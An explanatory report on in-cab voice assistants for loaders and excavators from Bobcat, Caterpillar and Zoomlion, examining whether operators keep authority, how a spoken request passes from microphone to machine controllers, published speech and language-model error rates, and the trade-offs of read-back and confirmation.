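# Voice assistants and hands-on automation in heavy machinery: how operators keep authority over the machine

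## The machines, the operator's work and the assistants now in the cab

A voice assistant for heavy machinery is software in the cab that takes a spoken question or request and either answers it or changes something on the machine. Bobcat, which makes small loaders and belongs to South Korea's Doosan group, began offering one to American buyers in 2026. Caterpillar, the world's largest maker of heavy equipment, has shown one in an excavator, and the Chinese manufacturer Zoomlion has also shown one. These assistants add to older automation, such as functions that keep a bucket level or hold an arm below a set height while the operator works the joysticks. Makers promise that the operator, who drives the machine and works its arm or attachment from the cab, stays in control. Judging that promise requires some knowledge of the machines and the places where they work.

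### Loaders, excavators and their joysticks

A skid-steer loader is a short, heavy machine with a cab in the middle and a pair of lift arms that reach forward past it. Its wheels don't turn to steer, so the operator runs the wheels on one side faster than those on the other, which makes the tyres skid and lets the machine spin almost on the spot. A compact track loader does the same work on rubber tracks, which spread its weight over soft ground. Either machine can swap its bucket for a snow blower, a mulcher that shreds brush, or a breaker that hammers concrete. Many of these attachments run on auxiliary hydraulics, which is oil that the loader pumps to the front of the arms. Although these loaders are called compact, the larger Bobcat models have 115 horsepower and lift to 12 feet, according to Recreation Management's *Bobcat Company Unveils Next Evolution of Compact Loaders* (2026), which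 carries the maker's own announcement.

An excavator digs with a bucket at the end of an arm. The arm has a long inner section called the boom and an outer section called the stick. The cab and arm are part of the upper body, which rotates on a tracked base.

In the most common joystick layout for loaders, the left joystick drives and steers, and the right one raises the arms and tilts the bucket. Some loaders have hand levers and foot pedals instead. In the standard excavator layout, the left joystick moves the stick and swings the upper body, the right one moves the boom and bucket, and separate levers in front of the seat drive the tracks. To scoop soil, the operator may have to move the stick, boom, bucket and upper body at once, coordinating them by feel, so an operator has no free hand while digging.

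The joysticks are proportional, so a larger push produces a faster movement. Settings determine how fast and how abrupt that movement is. Bobcat's Pro loaders have four drive modes, which change how the machine responds to the same push. Changing the mode does not move the machine, but it affects every movement that follows. Balanced gives a smooth, predictable response for grading and confined sites, Agile is for everyday work, and Dynamic accelerates more sharply. Bobcat recommends Charged, the fastest, for experienced operators in open areas.

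### The hazards around the machine

A jobsite changes while people work on it. An excavator digs away the ground beside it, rain softens a slope, and a new trench blocks the space where a loader used to turn. Gas pipes and power cables lie underground, and there may be electric lines overhead within reach of a raised boom. The machine's body blocks part of the operator's view. Caterpillar (2026) counts the blind spots behind machines among the most persistent safety risks on jobsites, and skid-steer loaders spend much of their time reversing in tight spaces (Heavy Equipment Guide, *Construction industry highlights at CES 2026*, 2026). Ground workers share that space on foot to guide loads, check levels or lay pipe.

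Safety agencies group many of the resulting accidents as "struck-by" injuries, a term that CDC's *Preventing Struck-by Injuries in Construction* applies to a worker hit by a moving vehicle, by equipment, or by a falling or flying object. Official death counts use narrower categories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) reports that vehicles killed 369 people on foot at work in the United States in 2024, up 19 percent from 310 the year before. Sixty-one of those deaths happened in road work zones. Powered equipment that was running fatally struck, caught or compressed another 213 people, down from 226. A finer breakdown by the Bureau puts 44 of these deaths during maintenance, cleaning or testing, when the victim may well have been a mechanic.

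The same census has categories that correspond to the remaining hazards. Vehicles that overturned away from the road without a collision killed 98 people, exposure to electricity from all sources killed 130, and collapses of open trenches and excavations killed 18.

These figures cover every industry, including lorries in warehouse yards and machines in factories. For construction alone, Construction Owners' *Construction deaths fall in 2024* reports 244 deaths in transportation incidents, about 24 percent of the industry's total, and 161 in contact incidents. Both categories extend beyond heavy machinery, since the first includes crashes on public roads and the second includes falling materials. The totals include deaths caused by loaders and excavators, but the published categories do not list them separately.

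Nonfatal injuries are far more common than deaths. The National Safety Council's *Pedestrian Vehicle Incidents* reports 15,520 cases over 2023 and 2024 in which a vehicle or other mobile equipment hit a worker on foot and the injury led to absence, restricted duties or a job transfer. In construction, CPWR's *Fatal and Nonfatal Struck-By Injuries in the Construction Industry, 2011–2019* (2021) counted 20,600 nonfatal struck-by injuries in 2019, a quarter of the industry's nonfatal injuries, but this includes injuries from flying and falling objects. These figures show that heavy moving equipment is a serious danger to people near it, but they cannot be used to compare injuries before and after voice assistants were introduced, because the event categories do not separate machines with an automated function switched on from those without one.

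### What "hands on the controls" means

Bobcat (2026) presented its assistant, Jobsite Companion, at the CES technology show in Las Vegas in January and promised that it would automate more than 50 functions "without taking hands off the controls". This is close to the opposite of the "hands-free" driving in car advertising, because the operator still drives the loader and lifts the load with both hands on the joysticks. The assistant is meant to save the operator from reaching for the cab's switches, buttons and touchscreen menus.

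In a demonstration that Equipment World filmed for *Watch Bobcat's New In-Cab AI* (2026), the Bobcat engineer Chad Swenson described an experienced operator who crosses the site to start a different task and wants the machine to respond differently. Without the assistant, the operator stops, takes off a glove and digs "three layers deep" into the display. With it, the operator holds down a microphone button on the joystick and asks for the change while driving. Swenson also said that speech could now do pretty much anything the operator's hands could do, but none of his examples involved digging. They were work lights, the backup camera, the set-up for an attachment, a correction for a loader that drifts to one side, and the response rates of the controls.

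The saving in time and attention is plausible, since nobody can watch a ground worker and read a third-level menu at once. The drawback is that Swenson's operator changes the setting while the machine is moving instead of stopping first.

Bobcat's count of "50+ machine functions" measures how many controls the assistant can reach, and is a poor measure of how much the loader does on its own. The product page, Bobcat's *Jobsite Companion*, gives no complete list, but it names drive modes, ride control (which cushions the lift arms as the loader travels), bucket levelling, wipers, washers, work lights and auxiliary controls. A single wipe and a faster drive mode each add to the total, although a mistake with the wiper leaves a dirty window and a mistake with the drive mode can send the loader forward harder than the operator expects. The word "automating" also overstates what happens with many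 of these functions, since an operator who says "single wipe" and gets one wipe has used a switch by voice. With bucket levelling, the loader does adjust the bucket's angle by itself as the arms rise, but it does so whether the operator turned the function on by speech or by hand.

Hands-on automation means a function that the machine performs while the operator keeps both hands on the joysticks. Advertising uses the term more broadly. The operator can switch on such a function with a voice assistant or a button, and much of what the assistant does doesn't involve moving the machine.

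### The assistants and their status

In January 2026 Bobcat showed Jobsite Companion as prototype technology and said that the products on its stand were not yet commercially available. In March, at the CONEXPO construction fair, Bobcat (2026) introduced it as an option for the American market on the new Pro loaders, four skid-steer and four compact track models that it planned to deliver to selected dealers from summer 2026. By 30 June, in an announcement about an award, Bobcat (2026) was describing it as commercially available. Buyers get it with the Advanced equipment package, and a later version of the *Jobsite Companion* product page also lists it with the land-clearing package of one track loader, the T86-2. The cheaper Classic loaders do not offer it. Bobcat's announcements do not give the number of machines sold with the assistant or any measure of how often it carries out a request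 correctly.

The assistant is push-to-talk, listening only while the operator holds the button on the left joystick. It runs on the machine without an internet connection. It can change settings, answer questions about fault codes and maintenance, and track the cost of a job against the estimate. In Bobcat's example, an operator clearing snow says "create a new job", names the site, lets the assistant apply the settings for the snow blower, and then reports the job as finished. Bobcat seems to have scaled back some of its early plans. In the January announcement it described adjusting attachment settings to the environment, but it now describes matching them to the attachment.

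Jobsite Companion does not "operate the machine independently", in Bobcat's words, but it is easy to confuse with two other Bobcat technologies. One is radar, sold as a separate option, that can slow or stop a reversing loader. The other is a driverless S76 loader, which the company demonstrated clearing manure from a turkey barn in November 2026, according to The Construction Index's *Bobcat trials autonomous skid-steer loader* (2026).

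Caterpillar's equivalent, the Cat AI Assistant, has moved more slowly into the cab. Equipment World's *Hey, Cat* (2026) has the transcript of the company's CES demonstration, in which an employee sat in a Cat 306 compact excavator. He opened each request with "Hey Cat", a wake word, meaning a phrase that makes an always-listening microphone start taking a request. The assistant told him which joystick moved what, reported 937 hours on the machine and 31 percent idle time over the past week, and reminded him to fasten his seat belt. Only one request in the demonstration changed how the excavator could move. When he asked how to avoid the mock power lines overhead, the assistant offered to set a ceiling that the boom could not pass.

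In January Caterpillar (2026) said that the in-cab version was in the final stages of validation, and Equipment World's *Cat's Voice-Controlled AI Assistant Opens New Doors for Productivity, Safety* (2026) expected it soon. As of 1 March, Caterpillar had launched the assistant in its websites and apps but was still showing a prototype in the cab. In August its product page, *The Cat AI Assistant*, still said that timing for the cab "isn't set yet". Parts of that page may predate the March announcement, since the page gives 1.5 million connected machines and the announcement gives 1.6 million. In September Caterpillar's digital chief, Ogi Redzic, talked as though operators were already using the voice coaching, in Observer's *Caterpillar's Digital Chief Ogi Redzic on How A.I. Is Redefining Construction Work* (2026), but he named no machine that a customer could buy with it. Caterpillar appears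 to sell the office version but has yet to announce a date for the in-cab version.

Zoomlion launched what it calls an AI excavation robot at the bauma China fair in Shanghai on 24 November 2026. The machine has a cab, where the operator can use speech to check the equipment's status, look up technical information, and control the windows, lighting and air conditioning. Zoomlion (2026) lists no spoken control over the arm or the tracks. The excavator can also build walls and align pipes autonomously, using a different model that works from camera images. The company does not say whether a spoken request can start those tasks or when the excavator will go on sale.

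Among other manufacturers at CES, Deere showed a road paver that controls its own width, position and direction, and Kubota announced a commercial version of an autonomous vineyard tractor. Heavy Equipment Guide's field report describes no voice assistant from either company. That is thin evidence about their wider plans, but it shows that manufacturers can automate much of a machine's motion without adding a voice assistant.

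### Why makers want speech in the cab

Makers first justify the assistants by pointing to a labor shortage. Bobcat cites a projection that 41 percent of the American construction workforce will retire by 2031. Redzic says that nearly 40 percent of current operators will retire by the same year, and that construction jobs take twice as long to fill as they did before the pandemic. The two retirement figures are very close even though they describe different groups, so they may well come from a single estimate. Either way, makers expect newcomers to replace the retirees. Caterpillar's chief executive, Joseph Creed, told Fox Business that customers complain that new operators lack skill and take long to train, as quoted in *Construction giant unveils AI to help prevent job site accidents* (2026). He presented the assistant as a way to address the shortage, train operators and improve safety.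 Bobcat likewise says that its assistant makes it easier for new operators to get started and helps experienced ones work faster.

Workers in their first year accounted for 44 percent of construction injuries in claims that the insurer Travelers analysed, according to BD+C's *Nearly half of all construction injuries involved workers in their first year* (2026). Calculating their risk of injury would also require the share of all workers who are in their first year. The figure covers every construction trade, so it includes roofers' falls as well as loader accidents.

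It is unclear whether an assistant makes a novice safer, and none of the makers' announcements described here reports a trial comparing novices with and without one. An assistant can help by explaining a control that a novice would otherwise guess at. But novices, for whom makers chiefly design these systems, are also the least equipped to notice a bad answer. If the assistant gives the wrong setting for a mulcher, an experienced operator is likely to feel it in the first few seconds, while a novice has no memory of how the right setting feels.

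### Four tests of authority

Bobcat says that the operator "remains in control". The phrase is too vague to check, because a person can control a machine in some ways but not others. It is more useful when split into four tests: an operator has authority over the machine if they decide what happens, know what is happening, can stop it, and can fairly be held responsible for the result.

In Caterpillar's power-line demonstration, an employee raised the boom while a colleague watched the gap and called out when it was close enough. The employee then asked for a height limit at that point, so he made the whole decision, including where the boom would stop. The decision is more divided when an operator sets up an attachment on a Bobcat loader. The operator names the attachment and accepts the offer, but Bobcat has chosen the values that the loader will apply.

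To know what is happening, an operator must know which settings are in force and what the next push of the joystick will do. After the request, the employee looked for a green line on the control panel and then gave the ceiling "a slight test" by pulling the joystick back to see whether the boom stopped, rather than relying on the spoken confirmation. An operator can hold the joysticks the whole time and still not know which settings are in force. Suppose a colleague on the previous shift left a loader in the Charged mode. The next operator chooses every movement and can halt any of them, but the first push in a narrow yard brings more speed than intended.

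The power to stop the machine counts only if it works in the time available. A menu that cancels a function does not help an operator whose bucket is a second away from a ground worker. The same applies to overriding functions that hold the machine back, since a motion limit may block the movement an operator needs to get clear of danger.

Accountability depends on the other three. Bobcat states on its product page that the operator is "responsible for controlling the machine and performing the work", and an employer or a court may start from the same position. But holding the operator responsible is fair only to the extent that they chose the action, had the means to know its effect, and could have prevented the harm.

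## How a spoken request becomes a machine action, and where it goes wrong

When an operator says "turn on the work lights," several pieces of software must handle those words correctly before the lamps come on. An error in any of them can leave the lamps off or change something else on the machine. Bobcat engineer Chad Swenson used this request in his demonstration, and its result is easy to check because the operator can see the lights. A request for a faster drive mode would go through much the same stages, but the operator may not feel the result until the next push of the joystick.

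Caterpillar's design is better documented than Bobcat's. NVIDIA's *Steel, Sensors and Silicon* names the computer and software behind the CES demonstration, much of which NVIDIA supplied. The published details are enough to trace the path that a request for work lights would probably take, although Caterpillar's employee did not make that request on stage.

### From the microphone to the lamps

The operator first has to mark the words as a request, by holding the microphone button on a Bobcat loader or by saying "Hey Cat" in the Cat excavator. A failed activation does little harm, because the operator hears no reply and tries again. A false activation is harder to catch, because the operator isn't waiting for a reply. An operator who presses the button late may send only "on the work lights", which still makes sense. Releasing it early can cut "off" from "switch the work lights off", leaving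 it unclear whether the operator wants the lights on or off.

Speech recognition software then converts the sound into text. Caterpillar's demonstration ran Parakeet, a speech model in NVIDIA's Riva software, on a Jetson Thor, a computer for running AI models inside robots and industrial machines. The software can drop, add or replace words. Many of these errors are harmless, but replacing "on" with "off" reverses the request.

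Software can repair some recognition errors by comparing the text with the commands it supports. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026), a paper on a spoken version of a children's programming tool, describes two such methods. Phonetic matching converts words into codes for how they sound, so a mispronounced word can still match the right command. Fuzzy matching counts the letters that must change to turn one string into another. Either method might recover "work lights" from "work lice". Neither is much help with "on" and "off", which are both valid words and only two letter changes apart. If the matching is too loose, the software can also mistake a stray remark for a command.

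The text next goes to a language model. Caterpillar used Qwen3 4B, a small model with about four billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It runs on the machine's own computer through vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently. NVIDIA uses the model to work out what the operator wants and to compose the reply. Older voice controls typically needed a fixed phrase, whereas a language model can also understand "it's getting dark, give me some light". But it may also find a plausible meaning in a badly garbled sentence. The best safeguard is for the assistant to ask the operator a question, such as whether they want the front or the rear lights.

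To make the machine act, the model must turn its interpretation of the request into a function and a value, such as "work lights" and "on". It may pick the wrong function, the wrong value, or a function that doesn't exist. Some requests, such as "a bit faster", also depend on the machine's current setting. Caterpillar's Helios data platform supplies information about the machine, but it is unclear how that information reaches the model. NVIDIA writes that the language model needs no cloud link, while Equipment World describes Helios as operating in the cloud. Perhaps the excavator stores a copy, which would be good enough for a service schedule. A request about a current setting, however, needs a fresh reading from the machine itself.

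A language model could also produce the movements directly instead of choosing from a list of functions. Abbas and Beleznai (2024) tried this in *TalkWithMachines*, where GPT-4 wrote a simulated robot arm's path as a series of one-millimetre steps along each axis. The model failed more often when the sequences were long and repetitive, and did better after the researchers shortened the notation and split the path into stages. They note that people in safety-critical industries often advise against using language to control machines at this level, and prefer methods that engineers can verify are safe. Having the model name a function is much safer, because the model only chooses the action and conventional software carries it out.

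An ordinary program can then compare that choice with the allow-list, the fixed set of functions and values that the assistant may request. This check gives the same answer every time, so it reliably blocks an invented function or a value outside the permitted range. It doesn't catch a valid request that the operator didn't intend. If the recogniser has turned "on" into "off", the request to switch the lights off passes. Neither NVIDIA's account nor Bobcat's product page mentions an allow-list, although Bobcat's count of more than 50 functions suggests that the company limits what the assistant can request. The damage a valid but unwanted request can do depends on which functions are on the list.

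An approved request has to reach the machine's controllers, the small computers that switch lamps, operate valves and regulate the engine. The message may get lost, or a controller may reject it because of a fault. The assistant can detect both problems if the controller reports its new state and the software compares that with the request. This check can still miss a failed bulb, because the controller may correctly report that it has switched on the circuit.

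Caterpillar has not published how its assistant connects to the controllers. In January the company wrote that the assistant could "assist with directing the machine", while Equipment World's *Caterpillar, Nvidia Team Up to Transform Machines and Manufacturing* describes voice activation "to enable settings". If a spoken request takes the same route as a touch on the screen, any limits Caterpillar built into the menu still apply. A direct connection to the controllers would need its own limits.

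Finally, the assistant replies. In Caterpillar's design, a speech model called Magpie speaks the answer, which also appears on the monitor. This step can go wrong because a language model can compose "the work lights are on" from the request alone, even if they are off, though in this case the operator can look at the lights to check. Abbas and Beleznai instead fed the robot's state back to the model and had it describe that state in words. This gives the operator better information if the description is correct.

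Short words such as "on" and "off" are easily misheard. In Equipment World's transcript of the Caterpillar demonstration, the assistant says that the height ceiling "has been turned off" just before the employee says that it is on. This is probably a transcription error, since the same transcript renders "Hey Cat" as "Hey, Pat". In the transcript of Swenson's demonstration, a request to turn the lights on is similarly followed by words about the lights being off. Neither transcript is evidence that an assistant failed, but an operator who misheard a reply in the same way could believe a height limit was off when it was on.

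### What Bobcat discloses

Bobcat has published much less about its software. In January it announced that Jobsite Companion used a "proprietary AI large language model". It has not named the model, given its size, or identified the computer or the speech recogniser. "Proprietary" could describe a model that Bobcat trained from scratch or a public model that it adapted. The Korea Times' *CES 2026 Doosan Bobcat introduces AI voice control for compact equipment* (2026) adds engine speed and the radio to the functions listed on the product page. Engine speed matters more because on many machines it affects how much oil the hydraulic pumps deliver.

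Because the assistant works without an internet connection, a weak signal cannot delay a reply, but the model has to fit on a computer that can survive in a loader, which rules out the largest models. Bobcat does use a connection for over-the-air updates. An update may improve recognition, but it may also change how the assistant responds to a phrase that has worked for months. Bobcat doesn't explain how it tests updates or whether it tells operators what has changed.

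Bobcat promises that its system responds "instantly", and NVIDIA describes the Caterpillar software as having low latency, meaning little delay, but neither gives a figure. Even a short delay can cause trouble if the operator assumes that the first request failed and repeats it. For example, repeating a request for more engine speed may raise it twice, whereas repeating a request to turn on the lights has no further effect.

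### Push-to-talk and wake words

With Bobcat's push-to-talk button, the operator deliberately marks when a request begins and ends. With Caterpillar's wake word, "Hey Cat", software has to detect the start of a request in everything the microphone picks up during a shift. If the software accepts only a very close match, it will miss real requests in noise. Accepting looser matches will catch more of those requests, but also more remarks that only sound like the wake word.

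Two-way radios could activate the assistant in the wrong cab. If the operators of several Cat excavators share a radio channel and one of them says "Hey Cat" while transmitting, the phrase comes out of the speaker in every other cab. The same could happen when a foreman explains the assistant over the radio. Software that recognises the operator's voice, or a microphone that picks up sound mainly from the seat, would reduce the problem. Caterpillar has not said whether its assistant uses either, and neither Caterpillar nor NVIDIA has published how often "Hey Cat" activates the assistant by mistake or fails to activate it.

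The nearest measurement is for a simpler task, detecting whether anyone is speaking. *SigmaCollab* (2025) describes recordings of people doing physical tasks with help from an AI assistant. The time that the software wrongly marked as speech, plus the speech that it missed, averaged 12.4 percent of the total duration of real speech. This figure does not directly measure false wake words, but it suggests that finding the start and end of a request is a real source of error. A button largely removes that source, at least for an operator who presses it in time.

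Push-to-talk also has problems. While the operator holds the button, the microphone can still pick up a radio or a passenger, and those words may end up in the request. Pressing the button also takes a thumb or finger on a joystick that the operator may be moving precisely, and the operator could press it by accident when the machine hits a bump. A wake word doesn't require a hand, which makes it attractive for questions, where a false activation usually causes nothing worse than an unwanted answer.

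Push-to-talk is the safer choice for changes to the machine, because an operator who has not pressed the button can be fairly confident that no overheard conversation will alter a setting. A manufacturer could also let a wake word start a question but require the button for a change.

### Recognising speech near a running machine

Engineers usually measure recognition with the word error rate. They count the words that the software substituted, deleted or inserted, and divide by the number of words actually spoken:

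$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words spoken}} \times 100$$

"Turn on the work lights" has five words, so one wrong word gives an error rate of 20 percent. The rate is the same whether the software misses "the" or replaces "on" with "off". A word error rate therefore does not translate directly into a rate of wrong actions.

The speech recognition software's word error rate gives a rough idea of the risk. If the software gets each word wrong 4 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, a five-word request has about an 18 percent chance of containing at least one error. A language model can work out the meaning despite many of these errors, so the share of wrong actions should be lower. But the model often can't infer the words that matter most, such as "on", "off", "up", "down" and numbers, from the rest of the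 sentence.

None of the makers has published an error rate for its assistant, either for recognising words or for carrying out requests. None of the studies considered here reports a test from the cab of a working loader or excavator. The available measurements come from other devices and other kinds of noise, and they vary widely.

The type of noise seems to matter at least as much as the volume. *Oído* (2026) describes a speech recogniser small enough to run on a five-dollar chip, tested on 300 recorded sentences mixed with real background noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels, where the speech has about three times the power of the noise, car noise added less than 0.3 percentage points to the word error rate. Kitchen or living room noise added about one to two points. Cafeteria noise, which included other people talking, added 4.7 to 6.0 points, more than doubling the error rate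 of the versions tested. In a cab, steady engine noise may therefore be less of a problem than its volume suggests, while radio chatter may be worse. The test did not include anything like a breaker hammering concrete, which resembles neither engine noise nor speech.

Louder background noise also increases recognition errors. *LUMO (Lightweight Unified Multilingual Orchestrator)* (2026) tested an offline voice assistant on a Raspberry Pi 5, an inexpensive single-board computer. Its word error rate was 4.1 percent in a quiet room at 30 decibels, 6.8 percent in office noise at 50 decibels and 14.2 percent in a public place at 70 decibels. At 14.2 percent, again assuming independent errors, more than half of five-word requests would contain a wrong word.

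Other results are far better or far worse at similar or lower noise levels. In *Lip-Siri* (2026), two volunteers gave spoken commands to Apple's Siri, which recognised 98 percent of them in a quiet room and 31 percent with interfering audio at 50 decibels. The exact figure deserves little weight because this was a side test with only two volunteers, in a paper promoting a rival method. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) found almost no effect from noise. When one person spoke to a robot from about a metre away, simulated noise raised the share of wrong characters only from 6.71 to 7.18 percent. The same speaker's error rate was higher, at 7.87 percent, with a hand-held microphone in the laboratory, so differences of this size may well be chance.

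*A Synergistic Framework of Nonlinear Acoustic Computing and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a more confident claim, reporting that its own recogniser's accuracy is "frequently" above 96 percent in industrial and traffic noise. That would be a good result if it held in a cab, but "frequently" doesn't specify how often accuracy falls below 96 percent or by how much, and those are the occasions that matter to an operator.

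A recogniser that does well on clean recordings can do much worse in use. Whisper tiny.en, a small English recogniser from OpenAI, had a word error rate of 5.6 percent on the clean sentences in *Oído*, but averaged 20.2 percent in the assistant in *SigmaCollab*. People busy with a task hesitate, trail off and turn away from the microphone, and the speech detector sometimes clips their words. An operator at work is more like these people than like someone reading sentences aloud. Caterpillar's Parakeet is a different model and may do much better, but a score from clean recordings would not be enough to show that.

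The largest gap in the evidence concerns accents and second languages. The paper on voice-controlled Scratch lists accent, age, speaking speed and pronunciation among the factors that affect accuracy, but does not measure the effect of accent. *Oído* gives indirect evidence because one of its test sets, Earnings-22, consists of company earnings calls with speakers from many countries. Whisper tiny.en, a small recogniser, made errors in 20.3 percent of words on these calls, compared with 19.7 percent on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. For Moonshine tiny, another small recogniser, the error rate was 32.4 percent on the calls and 17.5 percent on Common Voice. The calls also differ in sound quality and vocabulary, so accent cannot explain the whole difference. Still, only one of the two recognisers did much worse on the calls, which is a good reason to test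 each product with the people who will use it.

Bobcat and Caterpillar have published no results broken down by accent or first language, a serious omission for equipment they promote to inexperienced operators. An operator whose requests often fail may stop using the assistant and lose its benefits. The greater danger is to someone whose requests usually work but occasionally produce the wrong setting. An average over all operators would hide both cases.

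### A language model with three tools

Even when the request is transcribed correctly, the language model still has to choose the right function and value. Hofmann, Kreitlein and colleagues (2025) tested this stage separately in *Beyond touch-based HMI*. They worked with factory equipment, but their system's structure is close to that of an in-cab assistant.

The researchers connected language models to a Siemens programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that runs machinery. The connection used OPC UA, a standard that lets industrial equipment from different manufacturers exchange data. The models could communicate with the controller only through three tools, which are small programs that a model can call by name. One read a value, another overwrote it, and the third adjusted it by an amount or a percentage. The adjustment tool did the arithmetic, so a model that received "reduce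 the temperature by 10%" did not have to calculate the new temperature.

The instructions to each model listed the controller's variables and how to address them. The test used a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. After the tool ran, its result went back to the language model, which either called another tool or wrote a reply. Each request therefore needed at least two passes through the model, although Hofmann and colleagues give no response times.

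The researchers used GPT-5 Chat to write 50 commands and reviewed them themselves. Fifteen commands changed one variable, 15 changed two, 10 changed three and 10 changed all four. A command counted as correct only if every affected variable ended up with the right value. The commands were typed because the researchers considered factories generally too noisy to include speech in this test, so the results show how well the models interpreted text free of speech-recognition errors.

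GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano each got 48 of the 50 commands right, and GPT-5 mini got 49. Two models that anyone can download and run on their own computers, gpt-oss:20b and Qwen3 32B, each got 45. Across the five models, 15 of 250 attempts failed. Hofmann and colleagues sorted the errors into five types.

| What went wrong | Times | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model left out a minus sign | 9 | "Reduce speed by 10" raised it by 10 |
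| The model ran a tool twice | 3 | "Increase speed by 20" raised it by 40 |
| The model misread the verb | 2 | "Drop motorspeed 5" set the speed to 5 |
| The model adjusted a value it should have overwritten | 1 | "Adjust motorspeed to 30" raised it by 30 |
| The model asked for confirmation | 1 | Counted as a failure because it did not carry out the command |

The types add up to 16 because one failed command appears under two of them. The most common error is also the most worrying for heavy machinery, since the machine does the reverse of what the operator asked. An allow-list would pass the reversed command unless the resulting value fell outside the permitted range. Separate tools for raising and lowering a value could prevent some of these errors because the model would not have to supply a minus sign, although it could still choose the wrong tool. Commands that set a final value are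 safer than those that change a value by a given amount, because running them twice has no further effect. When Qwen3 32B carried out one request twice, the motor speed rose by double the intended amount, while the text field received the same word again.

The confirmation question is the only "failure" that an operator might welcome. Hofmann and colleagues reasonably marked it as wrong because they were measuring direct execution, but in a cab, asking about an ambiguous request is often the best available response. Not all the failures were clearly the model's fault, since a person might also wonder whether "drop motorspeed 5" means to lower the speed by five or to five.

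It is uncertain how far these results apply to Caterpillar, whose demonstration used a Qwen3 model with an eighth as many parameters as the one that scored 90 percent. The GPT-5 nano result shows that a smaller model isn't necessarily worse at this task. Caterpillar may also have trained its model on requests to excavators, while Hofmann and colleagues used theirs without any extra training. But the four variables in their test are far fewer than the 50 or more functions on a Bobcat loader, and an operator's speech will be messier than typed commands. In a later version of the paper, the researchers report that they transferred the method to a real spray-coating machine, which shows that it can work outside the test bench but not how well it would work in a cab.

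### Errors over a year

A small error rate adds up when people use an assistant all day. Suppose that an operator makes 60 requests a shift and that the whole chain, from microphone to controller, handles 97 percent of them correctly. Both figures are assumptions, since no maker has published either. The operator would then meet 1.8 errors a shift. For ten machines that each work 200 shifts a year, the total is

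$$60 \times 0.03 \times 200 \times 10 = 3{,}600 \text{ errors a year.}$$

If having the assistant read each request back lets operators catch 90 percent of the errors, 360 a year would remain, or about one every five or six shifts on each machine. If the chain were right only 90 percent of the time, as Qwen3 32B was with typed text, there would be 12,000 errors a year, and 1,200 would remain after the read-back.

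Most of these errors would probably be trivial. In some, the assistant would fail to recognise the request and nothing would change. If nine in ten requests concerned lights, wipers and similar functions, and errors were spread evenly, about 36 of the 360 would involve something more important. A fleet manager would want to know that smaller number, which a general accuracy figure would not show.

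In practice, the errors would not be spread evenly. In the test by Hofmann and colleagues, four of the five models failed on the same command. An operator who habitually words a request awkwardly, or whose accent the recogniser handles badly, could meet the same error every day while a colleague never sees it. A repeated error is at least easier to notice, and the operator can learn to avoid the phrase, though a new employee will not have had time to do so.

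### Read-back and confirmation

A read-back can come before or after the machine acts. In both companies' demonstrations the assistant acted first, then reported the result, as when Bobcat's answered "Displaying backup camera now". The operator can correct an error, but only after the wrong setting has taken effect. With confirmation, the assistant says what it is about to do and waits for approval, so an alert operator can prevent the error.

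If a read-back lasts two seconds and the answer takes one, confirming 60 requests adds three minutes to a shift, or 100 hours a year over the 2,000 shifts in the example. Three minutes a day is little, but each delay comes when the operator is waiting for something. Someone who asks for the backup camera while reversing needs the picture immediately. Listening and answering also take attention away from the work, which this time estimate doesn't include.

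A spoken confirmation can also be misrecognised, because "yes" and "no" pass through the same recogniser that may have caused the original error. A separate button is more reliable, provided the operator can't press it out of habit while releasing the microphone button.

Habit is the bigger problem. At 97 percent accuracy, an operator hears about 32 correct read-backs for each wrong one, so after a few weeks, pressing the button to approve may become part of making the request. Operators also expect to hear what they asked for, so they can easily miss a single wrong word, particularly over the noise of a breaker. If operators in the example caught only half of the errors instead of 90 percent, 1,800 a year would get through instead of 360.

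A more accurate assistant could make this worse. At 99 percent accuracy, the same fleet would produce 1,200 errors a year. Operators would hear 99 correct read-backs for each wrong one, so they would have even less reason to listen. If they caught half of the errors, 600 would remain, more than the 360 that attentive operators would miss with the less accurate assistant. These catch rates are also assumptions, and neither Bobcat nor Caterpillar has published how many errors operators notice. Without that measurement, a maker's accuracy figure would not be enough to determine how many errors go uncaught.

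The best way to get operators to pay attention to confirmation requests is to keep those requests rare. An assistant can switch on the work lights without asking, and ask only before a change that affects how the machine moves. It should also name the specific change, as in "Drive mode changes from Balanced to Charged", because "Done" could follow any request. After the change, the display should show the setting that the controller reports, because a reply based on a misunderstood request will repeat the misunderstanding.

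Testing the new setting, as Caterpillar's employee did with the height ceiling, would reveal an error at any stage of the chain, from a misheard word to a controller that did not act on the message. This test works well for a height limit because the operator can approach the limit slowly with the power lines in view. To test a drive mode, the operator has to drive the machine in it.

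## Which functions speech may change

The harm a misheard request can do depends mostly on the function it changes. Turning on the wrong lamp is a nuisance, while setting the wrong height limit can let an excavator's arm touch a power line. The functions that manufacturers have published fall into six classes, which run roughly from least to most dangerous.

The assistants already described perform most of these functions, but direct control of motion comes from an older machine, an excavator that Zoomlion launched in January 2022. The company said the excavator could recognise hundreds of spoken commands through a phone app, including "forward, backward and rotate (at any degree)" (Zoomlion, 2022).

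| Class | Published functions | What a wrong request can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Bobcat: fault codes, job costs. Caterpillar's demonstration: service dates, manuals | Mislead the operator |
| Comfort and visibility | Bobcat: wipers, washers, work lights. Zoomlion's 2026 excavator: windows, lighting, air conditioning | Distract the operator or spoil the view |
| Response settings | Bobcat: drive modes, ride control, bucket levelling, engine speed, steering drift | Make the same push of the joystick move the machine differently |
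| Attachment power | Bobcat: auxiliary controls, attachment settings | Run a tool at the wrong time or speed |
| Motion limits | Caterpillar's demonstration: height ceiling, floor above buried utilities | Let the arm reach a hazard |
| Motion | Zoomlion's 2022 excavator: driving, rotating, cutting a slope | Move the machine without a joystick |

Wrong information can cause harm once the operator acts on it. An operator who gets the wrong procedure for releasing hydraulic pressure could disconnect a hose while the oil inside is still under pressure. One safeguard is to show where an answer came from. *Tadano Adds In-Cab AI Voice Assistance to "heyTadano" App* (Thorpe, 2026) reports that the crane maker Tadano does this in heyTadano, an app that answers spoken questions and gives the manual sources for its facts.

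Bucket levelling belongs with the response settings, although it also moves the bucket. Without it, a loader's bucket tilts back towards the cab as the arms rise. An operator who wrongly believes levelling is on could lift a full bucket and spill rocks backwards.

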